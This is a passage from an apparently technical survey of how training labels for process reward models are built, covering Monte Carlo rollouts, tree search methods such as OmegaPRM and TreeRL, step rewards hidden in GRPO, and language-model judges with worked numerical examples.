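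In Zhang and colleagues' first trial, by contrast, PRMs trained on soft and hard labels both scored 40.2 on ProcessBench. They again found little difference after labelling 3 million examples. When they kept only the 1.5 million examples where a judge model agreed with the rollouts about the location of the first error, hard labels were substantially better on both ProcessBench and best-of-8. Wang and colleagues had found no substantial difference between the two kinds of label. *MM-PRM* (2025), which trained a PRM for mathematics problems with images, recommends soft labels.

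Hard and soft labels are closely related, despite the dispute over them. The average hard label for a step is 1 − (1 − *V*)<sup>*K*</sup>, the success rate of the best-of-*K* prover Setlur and colleagues used to measure progress. With eight rollouts, values of 0.05, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90 become average hard labels of 0.34, 0.83, 0.996 and 1.00. Given unlimited data, a PRM trained on hard labels would rank prefixes in the same order as one trained on soft labels, but would spread out the low values and squeeze the high ones together. This helps find errors if wrong steps mostly have values near zero. It is less helpful for search, which may have to choose between a prefix worth 0.5 and one worth 0.9.

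The training loss could explain some of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues used cross-entropy for both soft and hard labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues used squared error for soft labels and cross-entropy for hard ones, so their comparison changed the loss as well as the labels. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two losses on soft labels alone. In beam search on MATH-500, cross-entropy was 4.2 points better for a PRM based on DeepSeekMath-7B, but squared error was 0.8 points better for one based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is from the model family that Zhang and colleagues used. The loss is therefore unlikely to explain much of Zhang and colleagues' result, and it would not explain why hard labels did better than soft ones only after filtering.

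The filtering itself is a better explanation. It removes many of the errors in the hard labels, which are then close to true correctness labels. Soft labels still measure value after filtering. If two of eight rollouts succeed from a correct step on a hard problem, the step's soft label stays at 0.25, and the PRM learns to give a correct step a low score. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument, and ProcessBench tests this distinction between correctness and value. Their best-of-8 result is weaker evidence because they multiplied the step scores, which is a poor way to combine estimates of value.

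The 6.8-point advantage for soft labels in OmegaPRM is harder to interpret because Luo and colleagues do not explain how they decided which steps were correct in their small test set of MATH problems. If they used rollouts, the test would favour a PRM that had learned to predict rollout success. Until someone repeats the comparison with human labels and the same loss, Zhang and colleagues have the stronger evidence for error-finding on filtered data. Soft labels remain the natural choice for estimating value.

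Two arguments for soft labels are weaker than they look. *MM-PRM* notes that a sound step in a difficult problem may have a low success rate, so a threshold can mislabel it. A high threshold can do this, but a threshold of zero mislabels the step only when every rollout fails, whereas a soft label gives it a low score every time. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) argues that soft labels near 0.5 contribute weaker gradients, so uncertain estimates count for less in training. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the PRM's output is *r* − *y*, the predicted score minus the label, so a label of 0.5 has little effect only when the PRM already predicts about 0.5. If the PRM predicts 0.95, that label lowers the score with a gradient of 0.45, nine times as large as the gradient with which a label of 1 would raise it.

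### Where to put the threshold

A hard label can require more than one successful continuation before it marks a step as correct. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on their 3 million unfiltered examples, and results on both tests got worse as the threshold rose. They recommend a threshold of zero, which marks a step as correct if any continuation succeeds.

Requiring two successes out of eight rollouts instead of one reduces false positives but increases false negatives. For a wrong step from which 5% of rollouts succeed, the binomial probability of a false positive falls from 34% to 6%. For a correct step, the probability of a false negative rises from 17% to 50% if 20% of rollouts succeed, and from 43% to 81% if 10% do. This is a bad trade-off unless many of the steps with very few successes are wrong.

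In some datasets, many steps labelled correct may be false positives. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 565,096 solutions to problems with images, in which a step was labelled wrong only if all 16 rollouts from it failed. Only 3.57% of steps were labelled wrong. Li and colleagues trained PRMs on different quarters of the data, including one with the lowest average success rates and another chosen to favour solutions with both correct and incorrect steps. The shares of steps labelled wrong were similar, at 12.6% and 11.0%, but the second quarter produced the better PRM. They conclude that many steps with only a few successes out of 16 are false positives. The evidence is indirect, since the two quarters also contain different problems.

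Their result is consistent with the threshold experiment, because one success in 16 is weaker evidence that a step is correct than one in eight. The wrong step in the table passes 56% of the time with 16 rollouts and 34% with eight. The best threshold probably depends on *K*, and Zhang and colleagues tested only *K* = 8. Li and colleagues kept the threshold at zero and selected which solutions to train on, favouring those that contained both labels and whose positive steps had high success rates. Training on a tenth of the data, chosen this way, matched the performance of training on the full set.

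### Discarding rollouts that correct the step

Many false positives occur because a rollout corrects the mistake. To reduce these, Xie and colleagues use a judge model to check, for each rollout that reaches the right answer, whether any later step explicitly revises or rejects the step being labelled. If one does, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. Suppose 5% of rollouts repair a wrong step and the judge detects four in five of these repairs. The effective success rate falls to 1%, and the chance of a false positive with eight rollouts falls from 34% to 8%.

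They compared the labels with human ones from PRM800K, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both rollout policy and judge, correction raised F1 from 0.521 to 0.685 and accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2%. The gain was smaller for models specialised in mathematics, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose F1 rose from 0.671 to 0.729. Larger rollout policies did not solve the problem on their own, as the 32-billion-parameter general model reached an F1 of only 0.549 before correction.

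Even the best corrected labels disagreed with the annotators on 29% of steps. Some of these disagreements reflect PRM800K's broader criteria for a good step. But the method cannot detect a rollout that reaches the right answer without openly correcting the mistake, and it does not correct false negatives.

To correct the remaining errors, Xie and colleagues use the PRM to revise its own training data. After training it once, they replace a label with the PRM's prediction wherever the two differ by more than a set margin, then train again. Over three rounds, the margin shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1. With 128,000 solutions, the average ProcessBench score was 30.4 for ordinary hard labels, 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the three rounds. Best-of-8 results improved much less, from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%, compared with 75.8% from taking the most common answer. The risk of this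 training is that a mistake the PRM makes consistently and confidently can become a label.

### Using the policy's own solve rate

SCAN (Self-Denoising Monte Carlo Annotation) does not use a judge. Ding and colleagues first sample 64 or 128 answers to each question to measure how often the policy solves it, and keep the questions with a high solve rate. They accept solutions with the right answer as fully correct and run rollouts only on those with a wrong answer.

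Ding and colleagues then adjust the labels in two ways. Rollouts tend to detect an error slightly late, so the labels are least certain for the steps just before the detected error. SCAN gives soft labels to a window of two steps before the detected error and hard labels to earlier steps. A window of zero would make every label hard, and one as long as the solution would make every label soft. They tried several lengths and found that a window of two steps worked well, which suggests that the choice between soft and hard labels need not be the same for every step.

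The other adjustment corrects for the strength of the rollout policy. The soft label becomes

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\hat V_t}{\text{solve rate on the question}},\ 1\right)$$

If a strong policy solves a question 80% of the time and succeeds from some step 40% of the time, the label is 0.5. A weaker policy with rates of 40% and 20% gives the same label. This makes it easier to combine labels from several models.

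On ProcessBench, which served as a stand-in for the training data, denoising cut the share of solutions with a wrong verdict from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen model and from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama model. At least part of this reduction comes from leaving out hard questions. Producing 197,000 training examples took 374.5 GPU hours, and the resulting PRM scored 59.1 on ProcessBench. The paper's main reported gain, 39.2 points, is over an untrained model prompted to act as a judge. In a fairer comparison, Ding and colleagues trained PRMs on 100,000 examples with a judge model's supervision added. The PRMs scored 60.8 with denoising and 52.5 without it.

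The PRM scored 80.9 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench but only 45.9 on olympiad problems. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that SCAN cannot detect wrong steps in solutions that reach the correct answer, because it never examines those solutions.

### Reducing the variance of soft labels

Sun and colleagues address the random error that comes from using few rollouts. They prove that the share of successes has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate based on the rollouts from one step, so a better estimate needs other information. Their method, Compound Monte Carlo Sampling (ComMCS), takes it from the next step of the solution, which already has rollouts of its own. The value of a prefix equals the average value after one more step by the same policy, so a weighted average of the two estimates is also unbiased:

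$$\tilde V_t = c\,\hat V_t + (1 - c)\,\hat V_{t+1}$$

The right weight *c* depends on how much the next step can change the value. Suppose *V<sub>t</sub>* is 0.5, each estimate uses eight rollouts and the value after the next step varies with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance of the current estimate is 0.25/8, or 0.031. The next estimate has a variance of 0.11, because it includes the variation between possible next steps. The best weight on the current estimate is 0.78, and the combined variance is 0.024, about the same as the variance from ten rollouts. Sun and colleagues report a similar gain in their simulation. Because the true variation is unknown in practice, Sun and colleagues estimate it from the PRM's predictions and leave the label unchanged if averaging does not appear to help.

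ComMCS had a modest effect on the trained PRMs. With DeepSeekMath-7B as the base model, best-of-32 accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 23.6% to 25.8%. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best-of-32 accuracy stayed at 29.0%, but best-of-64 accuracy rose by 1.2 points. These gains required no extra rollouts.

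## Labelling steps by tree search

Math-Shepherd discards its rollouts after counting the successes, even though each rollout completes a solution and each wrong one contains a mistake that the program could label. Tree search keeps the rollouts. The root of the tree is the problem to be solved, and every other node is the problem followed by the first steps of a solution. Rollouts from the same node are branches that share all the steps up to it. The program can then choose which branch to examine next, instead of putting the same effort into every step of every solution.

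The technique comes from Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which AlphaGo and other game-playing programs used to decide which moves to explore. A Go position allows at most 361 moves, but the next step of a solution could be almost any text, so the program can consider only a few sampled candidates. Reasoning is easier to search in one respect, because a language model can write a whole solution with little more effort than a single step. A program can therefore test a solution at its midpoint without first examining the earlier steps.

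### The OmegaPRM algorithm

OmegaPRM, which Luo and colleagues used to build their dataset of the same name, looks for the first error in a wrong solution by binary search. The program runs eight rollouts from the midpoint. If any succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. It keeps halving until the remaining piece is short enough to count as one step. In the paper's example, the first error is in step 7, and tests after steps 4, 6 and 7 give success rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0. The three tested prefixes become nodes of the tree.

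Each node *s* stores its success rate MC(*s*), which is the soft label of the prefix, and a visit count *N*(*s*). It also stores its rollouts, each with a score that helps decide which one to search next. For a rollout *r* of len(*r*) tokens, the score is

$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{\,1-\text{MC}(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\text{len}(r)/L}$$

Luo and colleagues set α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and *L* = 500. A 500-token rollout scores 0.83 if seven of the eight rollouts from its prefix succeeded, and 0.49 if only one did. At 1,000 tokens the first score drops to 0.74, so the search prefers shorter rollouts. An exploration term favours nodes that the search has rarely visited:

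$$U(s) = c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i N(s_i)}}{1 + N(s)}, \qquad c = 0.125$$

The program picks the rollout with the highest *Q* + *U*. Suppose it has made 25 visits in total, four of them to the node with seven successes and none to the node with one success. The totals for their 500-token rollouts are 0.83 + 0.13 = 0.95 and 0.49 + 0.63 = 1.12, so the program picks the rollout from the unvisited node. As visits accumulate across the tree, *U* shrinks and *Q* has more influence on the choice.

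The score favours wrong answers that start from promising prefixes. If the policy usually succeeds from a prefix, a failure probably contains an avoidable mistake, and a PRM that can detect such mistakes helps correct the policy. Luo and colleagues took the idea from Lightman and colleagues, who selected convincing wrong answers for their annotators. False negatives should also be rarer just after such a prefix. The search considers only rollouts from nodes with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1, because a prefix at 0 already counts as wrong and one at 1 has no wrong rollouts to search.

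After each binary search, OmegaPRM adds 1 to the visit count of the selected node, adds the new prefixes to the tree, and computes success rates and scores for their rollouts. Unlike AlphaGo, it does not pass results back from each leaf to the root. It stops after 100 searches per question, or earlier if no candidates remain.

### One search, with and without a false negative

Luo and colleagues divide solutions into pieces about one-sixteenth as long as an average solution. Testing all 16 pieces with eight rollouts each takes 128 rollouts, while binary search needs only four tests, or 32 rollouts. The table shows a search through a solution whose first error is in piece 11, then the same search with a single false negative at the first test.

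| Test | Every test accurate | False negative at piece 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After 8: some succeed, search 9–16 | After 8: all fail, search 1–8 |
| 2 | After 12: all fail, search 9–12 | After 4: some succeed, search 5–8 |
| 3 | After 10: some succeed, search 11–12 | After 6: some succeed, search 7–8 |
| 4 | After 11: all fail | After 7: some succeed |
| First error | Piece 11 | Piece 8 |

In the second search, piece 8 is sound but gets the label "wrong", and the program never tests the real error. The later results don't reveal the mislabelling, because the program would also get successes after pieces 4, 6 and 7 if piece 8 really were wrong. Testing every piece would probably produce some successes after pieces 9 and 10, which would contradict the label.

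Binary search is still less prone to this mistake than a program that tests every piece in order and stops at the first complete failure. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time from each sound prefix, each test of a sound prefix has a 17% chance of a false negative. The accurate binary search tests only two sound prefixes, so the chance of at least one false negative is 31%. The sequential program tests ten, which raises the chance to 84%. False positives can also cause errors in binary search. One lucky rollout after piece 12 would send the search to pieces 13 to 16, and piece 11 would then be labelled correct.

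### How much compute the tree saves

With the same compute, Luo and colleagues generated 200,000 data points by brute force and 15 million with OmegaPRM, 75 times as many. They trained their PRM on a random sample of 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM data points.

The algorithm as they describe it accounts for only a small part of that factor. Brute force uses eight rollouts per label. In the worked example, 32 rollouts label 11 pieces, ten as correct and one as wrong, which is about three rollouts per label. Reusing an old rollout avoids sampling a new solution, but the algorithm still needs eight new rollouts at every prefix it tests. The rest of the factor probably depends on what counts as a data point, which Luo and colleagues do not explain. A safer figure is a fourfold reduction in the rollouts needed to locate an error among 16 pieces.

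Tests of the trained PRM are better evidence that the data is useful. Gemini Pro answered each MATH-500 problem 64 times, and the PRM's scores weighted a vote among the answers. Accuracy was 69.4% with OmegaPRM's data, and 67.2% with either brute-force labels made using the same policy or an unweighted vote. For Gemma 2 27B, accuracy was 58.2% with OmegaPRM's data, 55.2% with brute-force labels and 54.7% with an unweighted vote. These results do not show how much of the benefit came from well-chosen solutions and how much from having more labels.

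### Training on values from the search

In standard MCTS, a step called *backup* passes the result at each leaf back up the tree and updates the average at every node on the way. These averages can serve as training targets. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used them to train a value model and a policy together, starting from DeepSeekMath-Base-7B and 15,000 questions with answers but no worked solutions.

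The value model is one extra layer on the policy's network. When the search reaches a final answer, it scores the answer +1 if it matches the key and −1 if not. When it reaches an unfinished solution, it uses the value model's prediction instead of running rollouts. If four searches pass through a step and return +1, −1, 0.4 and 0.2, the step's value is their average, 0.15. The untrained layer predicts values near zero, so the first useful information comes from finished solutions. Chen, Liao and colleagues built ten trees per question, then trained the policy on correct solutions and the value model on the backed-up values of both correct and incorrect ones. They did this for three rounds.

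These targets differ from Math-Shepherd's soft labels in two ways. The search visits promising branches more often, so the average tends to reflect how the policy performs with the search's help, which may succeed where the policy alone would not. The average also includes the value model's own predictions, so errors in them can pass into the next round's labels. On test problems, the value model scored some wrong solutions close to +1.

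AlphaMath raised accuracy on MATH from 33.2% to 53.6% with greedy decoding, in which the policy always picks its most likely next token. Running the full tree search on each test problem raised accuracy to 64.0% but took 10.1 seconds per problem. A beam search that kept three partial solutions and ranked them with the same value model was both more accurate and faster, reaching 66.3% in 2.3 seconds per problem.

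Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, also train a policy and a reward model from one search, but their reward model learns a different quantity. Their *quality value* starts at 0 and rises to 1 at a correct answer. If *m<sub>k</sub>* is the smallest number of further steps that leads to a correct answer in the tree, then

$$v_k = \max\!\left(v_{k-1} \pm \frac{1 - v_{k-1}}{m_k + 1},\ 0\right)$$

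The sign is plus if some branch from the step reaches a correct answer and minus otherwise. In a correct three-step solution to the baker's problem, the values are 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If the second step is instead "20 ÷ 4 = 5", and no branch from it ends in 4 bags, *m<sub>k</sub>* stays at 2 and the value falls from 0.33 to 0.11. The quality value measures both how much of the work is done and whether the solution can succeed, so a sound first step gets a low score even on an easy problem.

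Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues ran two rounds on three models and report continuous improvement, but only the average of three benchmarks improved continuously. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 30.0% with worked examples in its prompt to 34.3%, less than a point above two simpler self-training methods. The other two models fell from 29.3% to 24.4% and from 25.2% to 23.9%. The results for the reward model are better. With the same number of tokens, search guided by it reached 48.5% on MATH, compared with 42.5% for taking the most common answer. The method also needed more than an answer key to start, because its first reward model for science learned from 11,554 questions with correct worked solutions.

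A larger system, rStar-Math, has the policy write each step as an explanation with Python code, then runs the code. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that rStar-Math used 747,000 problems and four rounds of training, and that a 7-billion-parameter model reached 90.0% on MATH. Running the code catches computations that fail, but not irrelevant ones such as "20 ÷ 4 = 5", which would run without error.

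### Branching during reinforcement learning

A tree can also supply rewards directly to the policy being trained, without a separate reward model. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds new trees from the current policy's attempts at every update. Ordinary MCTS works poorly for this. With the same compute, it found a correct answer to fewer problems than independent sampling, and its many small steps run slowly on software designed to generate long texts in parallel.

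TreeRL instead starts with six complete attempts. In each one, it finds the two tokens the policy gave the lowest probability, excluding those near the end, and writes two new continuations from each. These forks often fall at words such as "Since", "But" and "wait". This produces 6 × (1 + 2 × 2) = 30 attempts for roughly the number of tokens in 16 independent ones, because the branches share their openings. On a set of 500 olympiad problems, forking at uncertain tokens produced at least one correct answer for 56.9% of them, compared with 54.8% for random forks and 52.4% for independent sampling. Independent sampling used about 11% fewer tokens than forking at uncertain tokens.

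The value *V*(*s*) of a step is the share of attempts passing through it that end correctly. Its reward adds its advantage over the whole set of attempts to its progress from the previous node, and divides by the square root of *n*, the number of attempts that pass through it:

$$R(s) = \frac{[V(s) - V(\text{root})] + [V(s) - V(\text{parent})]}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose 40% of all attempts succeed, 50% of attempts through the parent step succeed, and three of the four attempts through the step itself succeed. The step's success rate of 0.75 is 0.35 above the overall rate and 0.25 above the parent's, so its reward is (0.35 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.30. The division prevents a shared step from dominating training just because it appears in many attempts.

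With Qwen-2.5-14B, TreeRL averaged 44.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for training on independent attempts. For two other models, the gains were 2.1 and 1.3 points. Much of the gain seems to come from the extra attempts. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 30 attempts, the average fell to 41.3%, slightly below the baseline. Those 16 still had step rewards, but they may have been less varied than 16 independent attempts. Removing the progress term from the full version lowered the average by 1.3 points, so the step rewards appear to help a little. TreeRL's sampling took about twice as long, so comparing the two methods at an equal token budget favors TreeRL.

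Later work uses branching in other kinds of training. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) derives step rewards for agents in a similar way. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) combines tree search with policy-gradient learning, the family of methods that includes GRPO.

### The step rewards already in GRPO

Independent attempts can form a tree by accident if they begin with the same words. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that unmodified GRPO then assigns step rewards.

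In the group of four attempts at the baker's problem, the one that answered 4 had an advantage of +1.73, and the one that forgot to divide and answered 16 had −0.58. Suppose these two share their first two lines word for word. Training pushes the probability of those lines up by 1.73 and down by 0.58, for a net push of +1.15, so these correct lines become more likely even though one of the attempts failed. Only the last line of the attempt that answered 16, which no other attempt shares, gets the full penalty.

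In general, if the set λ contains the |λ| attempts that share a prefix, their advantages on its tokens add up to

$$\sum_{i \in \lambda} A_i = |\lambda| \cdot \frac{\text{mean}(r_i : i \in \lambda) - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

With right-or-wrong rewards, the first mean is the share of attempts from that prefix that succeeded, which is a soft label. The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight in the loss and that the policy is updated only once per batch of attempts.

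Sullivan and Koller then checked how often attempts overlap. While training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six attempts, they found shared prefixes in 99.8% of 6,700 groups. This is weak evidence of substantial overlap, because two attempts share a prefix if they open with the same word. Overlap did grow substantially during training as the policy's attempts became more alike. But once two attempts diverge, even by a paraphrase, every later token gets only the outcome reward. The theorem describes the update GRPO was already making, so it adds no information about which steps are good. However, it weakens the case for adding step rewards wherever attempts overlap heavily.

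The formula also shows a weakness in GRPO, because the factor |λ| multiplies the effect of a shared opening. Suppose three of six attempts share an opening and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The opening's advantage is about −0.2, and GRPO applies it three times, even though the group's best attempt begins with that opening. Sullivan and Koller's variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by |λ|, so the opening's negative advantage counts only once. TreeRL makes a milder correction of the same kind when it divides by √*n*, and removing this step lowered its score by 1.9 points.

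λ-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across two small models and five benchmarks. The average for the Qwen model rose from 48.4% to 55.8% in one setting and from 53.9% to 57.4% in another. The untrained model scored 51.8%, so ordinary GRPO had made it worse in the first setting, and some of the larger gain is recovery from a bad run.

### What tree search still needs

All of these methods check final answers against an answer key at some point in training. Tree search spreads the information from those checks over more steps but cannot replace it. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that search works best where a program can verify the result reliably, as in mathematics and code, and usually adds little on open-ended tasks. If an unreliable reward model guides the search instead, more searching can lower accuracy, because it finds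 more solutions that the model scores too highly.

The program also has to decide where each step ends. OmegaPRM can cut at any token, and Luo and colleagues suggest that steps need not be meaningful units. Their evidence is that the resulting pieces are about as long as the steps in other datasets, but this does not show that a PRM learns equally well from them. If a cut falls in the middle of an equation, the correctness of the prefix is hard to define, although its success rate can still be measured. TreeRL avoids fixed steps by branching at tokens where the model is uncertain, but its steps change from one attempt to the next.

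The compute and time that tree search requires remain a serious obstacle. Wei and colleagues list 16 to 128 rollouts per problem as typical for mathematics, and each round of search depends on the results of the last, which limits how much can run in parallel. DeepSeek-R1's developers tried MCTS but abandoned it.

A tree is also limited to steps that the policy writes. If the policy finds the key idea in one attempt out of 1,000, about 3% of trees built from 30 attempts will include it, and the search will label every route in the other trees as a failure. Training can shift this limit. AlphaMath's search solved more of the hardest training problems in later rounds, after the policy had learned from earlier successes, but this improvement depended on having those successes.

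## Using a language model as judge

Rollouts and tree search need an answer key, but a judge model can assess an attempt by reading it. The approach comes from work on making chatbots harmless. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 short principles. They gave a language model a conversation, two possible replies and one principle picked at random, and asked it to choose the less harmful reply. The model's 182,831 choices replaced human harmlessness labels in training a reward model, although people still supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. Part of that advantage may come from the crowdworkers' instructions, which told them to prefer replies that explained a refusal over evasive ones.

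### Setting up the judge

For a reasoning problem, the judge's input usually consists of the problem, the attempt split into numbered steps, and instructions. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, instruct the judge to grade the attempt as a student's work, mark each step correct or incorrect with no partial credit, and end with a yes or no on whether the answer is correct. Their prompt includes two worked examples to show the format, and a program extracts the verdicts from the judge's text. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, found that changing a few words in the prompt could move a judge's F1 score by three or four points.

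A developer who needs step labels has to ask the judge about individual steps, but asking it to find the error can also improve its verdict on the whole solution. Khalifa and colleagues tested three prompts on olympiad problems from ProcessBench and scored the judge only on whether it correctly accepted or rejected each solution. R1-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, scored 72.8 when asked for a critique and a single yes or no, 77.7 when asked to name the first wrong step before answering, and 73.3 when asked for a verdict on every step. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 50.6, 65.4 and 40.1 on the same three prompts. However, asking for the first wrong step increased the share of outputs with no usable verdict, from 13.3% to 17.0% for R1-Qwen-14B and from 7.9% to 18.3% for QwQ-32B-Preview.

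The judge can rate one attempt at a time or compare two. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, argue for comparison on tasks such as fiction writing, because it is easier to pick the better of two stories than to give either one a mark out of ten. Ratings also bunch together near the top of the scale as the policy improves, whereas comparisons still separate the attempts. In a group of *G* attempts, each attempt's reward is its win rate against the others:

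$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\mathbf{1}[\text{the judge prefers attempt } i \text{ to attempt } j]$$

An attempt that beats two of three rivals gets 0.67. Comparing every pair of *G* attempts takes *G*(*G* − 1)/2 comparisons, so 16 attempts need 120 comparisons, whereas rating each one separately takes only 16 ratings. A worse problem for reasoning is that each comparison has exactly one winner, so the average reward is always 0.5, however good or bad the group is. If all four attempts at the baker's problem are wrong, the best-written one can still win every comparison, and training will then make that answer more likely. Comparison therefore suits tasks where quality is a matter of degree, but separate ratings are better when an attempt can simply be wrong.

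Reasoning before the verdict uses more tokens but can make a judge much more accurate. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter judges on the same labels. The one that gave its verdict directly scored 60.0 on ProcessBench, and the one that first wrote out an analysis scored 75.2. Rahman and colleagues' judge scored slightly lower when it explained first (65.7) than when it gave its verdict directly (67.5), although the explaining version was the better reward in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues started from a model already trained to reason at length, while Rahman and colleagues started from an ordinary one, which may be why reasoning first raised the score only in *GenPRM*.

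Reasoning also makes the final verdict overconfident. Once the judge has argued for one option, it assigns that option a probability close to 1, even if another sample would have argued for the opposite. When the judge wrote no reasoning, Bai and colleagues got much better results by training on its probabilities than on its choices alone. When it did write reasoning, they had to limit the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the assistant learned to give more extreme replies.

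Showing the judge a reference answer helps most when the judge could not have produced a good answer itself. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on a judge's ratings of medical answers and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The policy scored 23.9% when the judge had no reference and 31.7% when the judge could compare each answer with one. The case for a reference is less clear when the judge labels the steps of a mathematical solution.

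### More judging for better labels

Rahman and colleagues tested whether repeated judging could make up for the lack of an answer key. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and Qwen3-32B judged every solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer. Each step got the label that most of the 16 verifications gave it. They then randomly picked one verification that matched the majority on every step and used its text as a training example for a process reward model (PRM).

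They compared this with several ways of making the labels that take less compute. In self-critique, the judge verifies the solution, critiques its own verification, and then uses both to write a revised verification. The table shows how well PRMs trained on each set of labels found the first wrong step in ProcessBench solutions.

| How the judge made the labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| One verification | 63.9 |
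| One verification with self-critique | 65.8 |
| 16 verifications, vote on the whole solution | 66.6 |
| Vote on the whole solution, then self-critique | 66.9 |
| 16 verifications, vote on each step | 67.5 |
| Reference answer supplied | 66.4 |

The judge was the same throughout, so the gain from 63.9 to 67.5 comes from more judging, not a stronger model. Self-critique achieves about half of that gain with three calls to the judge instead of 16. A smaller judge, the same size as the model that wrote the solutions, improved by a similar amount, from 61.8 to 65.1. For a ten-step solution, voting takes only 16 verifications, each covering all ten steps, while rollouts at eight per step would take 80.

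Rahman and colleagues say the judge scores lower when given a reference because it focuses on the outcome. A judge given the answer of 4 bags may accept "36 − 20 = 14" if the attempt still ends in 4. When the attempt stops at 16, the mismatch may lead the same judge to mark a correct line as wrong. Voting on each step separately avoids this bias.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is uneven, because the reference-guided labels seem to come from one verification per solution and the labels they are compared with come from sixteen votes. The reference-guided labels score 2.5 points higher than labels from a single verification without a reference, so on average the reference helped more than it misled. Sixteen votes without a reference scored another 1.1 points higher. Another training run might not reproduce that gap, although it was larger for the version of the PRM that writes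 explanations. Rahman and colleagues don't report a vote among judges that had the reference, which might have scored higher than either method.

### When votes stop helping

How much a vote improves the labels depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each verdict on a step is right 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

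$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

and a majority of 15 is right 95% of the time.

Now suppose the judges all miss the same kind of error. They check the arithmetic but not whether the solution uses the right quantity, so they always approve "So she needs 5 bags" when it follows "20 ÷ 4 = 5". If one step in five contains such an error, and the judges are right on 87.5% of the others, their average accuracy is still 0.8 × 87.5% = 70%. Voting corrects nearly all the judges' mistakes on the other steps, but none on the steps with this error, because every judge approves them.

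| Votes per step | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 15 | 95% | 80% |

With three votes, the two cases look almost the same. Beyond three votes, the blind spot keeps accuracy at 80%. Discarding steps with a split vote would not help either, because the judges vote unanimously on the steps in the blind spot.

The judge in ScalePRM also evidently repeats some mistakes across verdicts. Its single verdicts matched the researchers' own annotations on 76% of steps. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over sixteen verdicts would be correct about 99% of the time, but the voted labels matched on only 89% of steps. Some of the shortfall may be due to debatable annotations. Khalifa and colleagues similarly found that eight critiques worked about as well as four.

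### Training a judge to check steps

An untrained judge often fails before it reaches a verdict. When Khalifa and colleagues used reasoning models as judges, some outputs repeated themselves until they hit the token limit, and others solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. Their trained judge, ThinkPRM, avoids most of these failures and needs very little training data. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write critiques of solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 whose verdict on every step matched the human label. Fine-tuning R1-Qwen-14B on these critiques raised its score on the olympiad problems from 72.8 to 87.3 and cut unusable outputs from 13.3% to 2.3%. The same training raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, half of whose outputs had been unusable, from 5.0 to 76.3.

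The 1,000 critiques contain about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of PRM800K. The judge trained on them still beat a conventional PRM built on the same model and trained on 712,000 of the PRM800K labels. A conventional PRM outputs only a score for each step. A model that can already reason about mathematics apparently needs the labels mainly to learn how to check a solution and when to stop. The labels do need to cover individual steps. When Khalifa and colleagues selected critiques only by whether the final verdict matched the answer key, the judge was clearly worse, even with almost twice as many critiques.

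GenPRM replaces the human labels with rollouts and an answer key. Zhao and colleagues estimate the value of each prefix and call a step correct if the value after it is at least 80% of the value before it. By this rule, "20 ÷ 4 = 5" in the baker's problem is wrong because it lowers the value from 0.75 to 0.25. The reasoning model QwQ-32B then writes an analysis of each step and a short Python script to check it, and a program runs the script and returns the output. Zhao and colleagues discarded about half of the solutions because the model's verdicts conflicted with the rollout labels, which left 23,000 training examples.

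The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with one verification per step and 80.5 when eight were averaged. These scores depend on finding the first error, so they are not comparable with ThinkPRM's. Most of GenPRM's improvement over direct verdicts comes from its written analysis. With eight verifications, it scored 79.3 using the analysis alone, and running code added 1.2 points.

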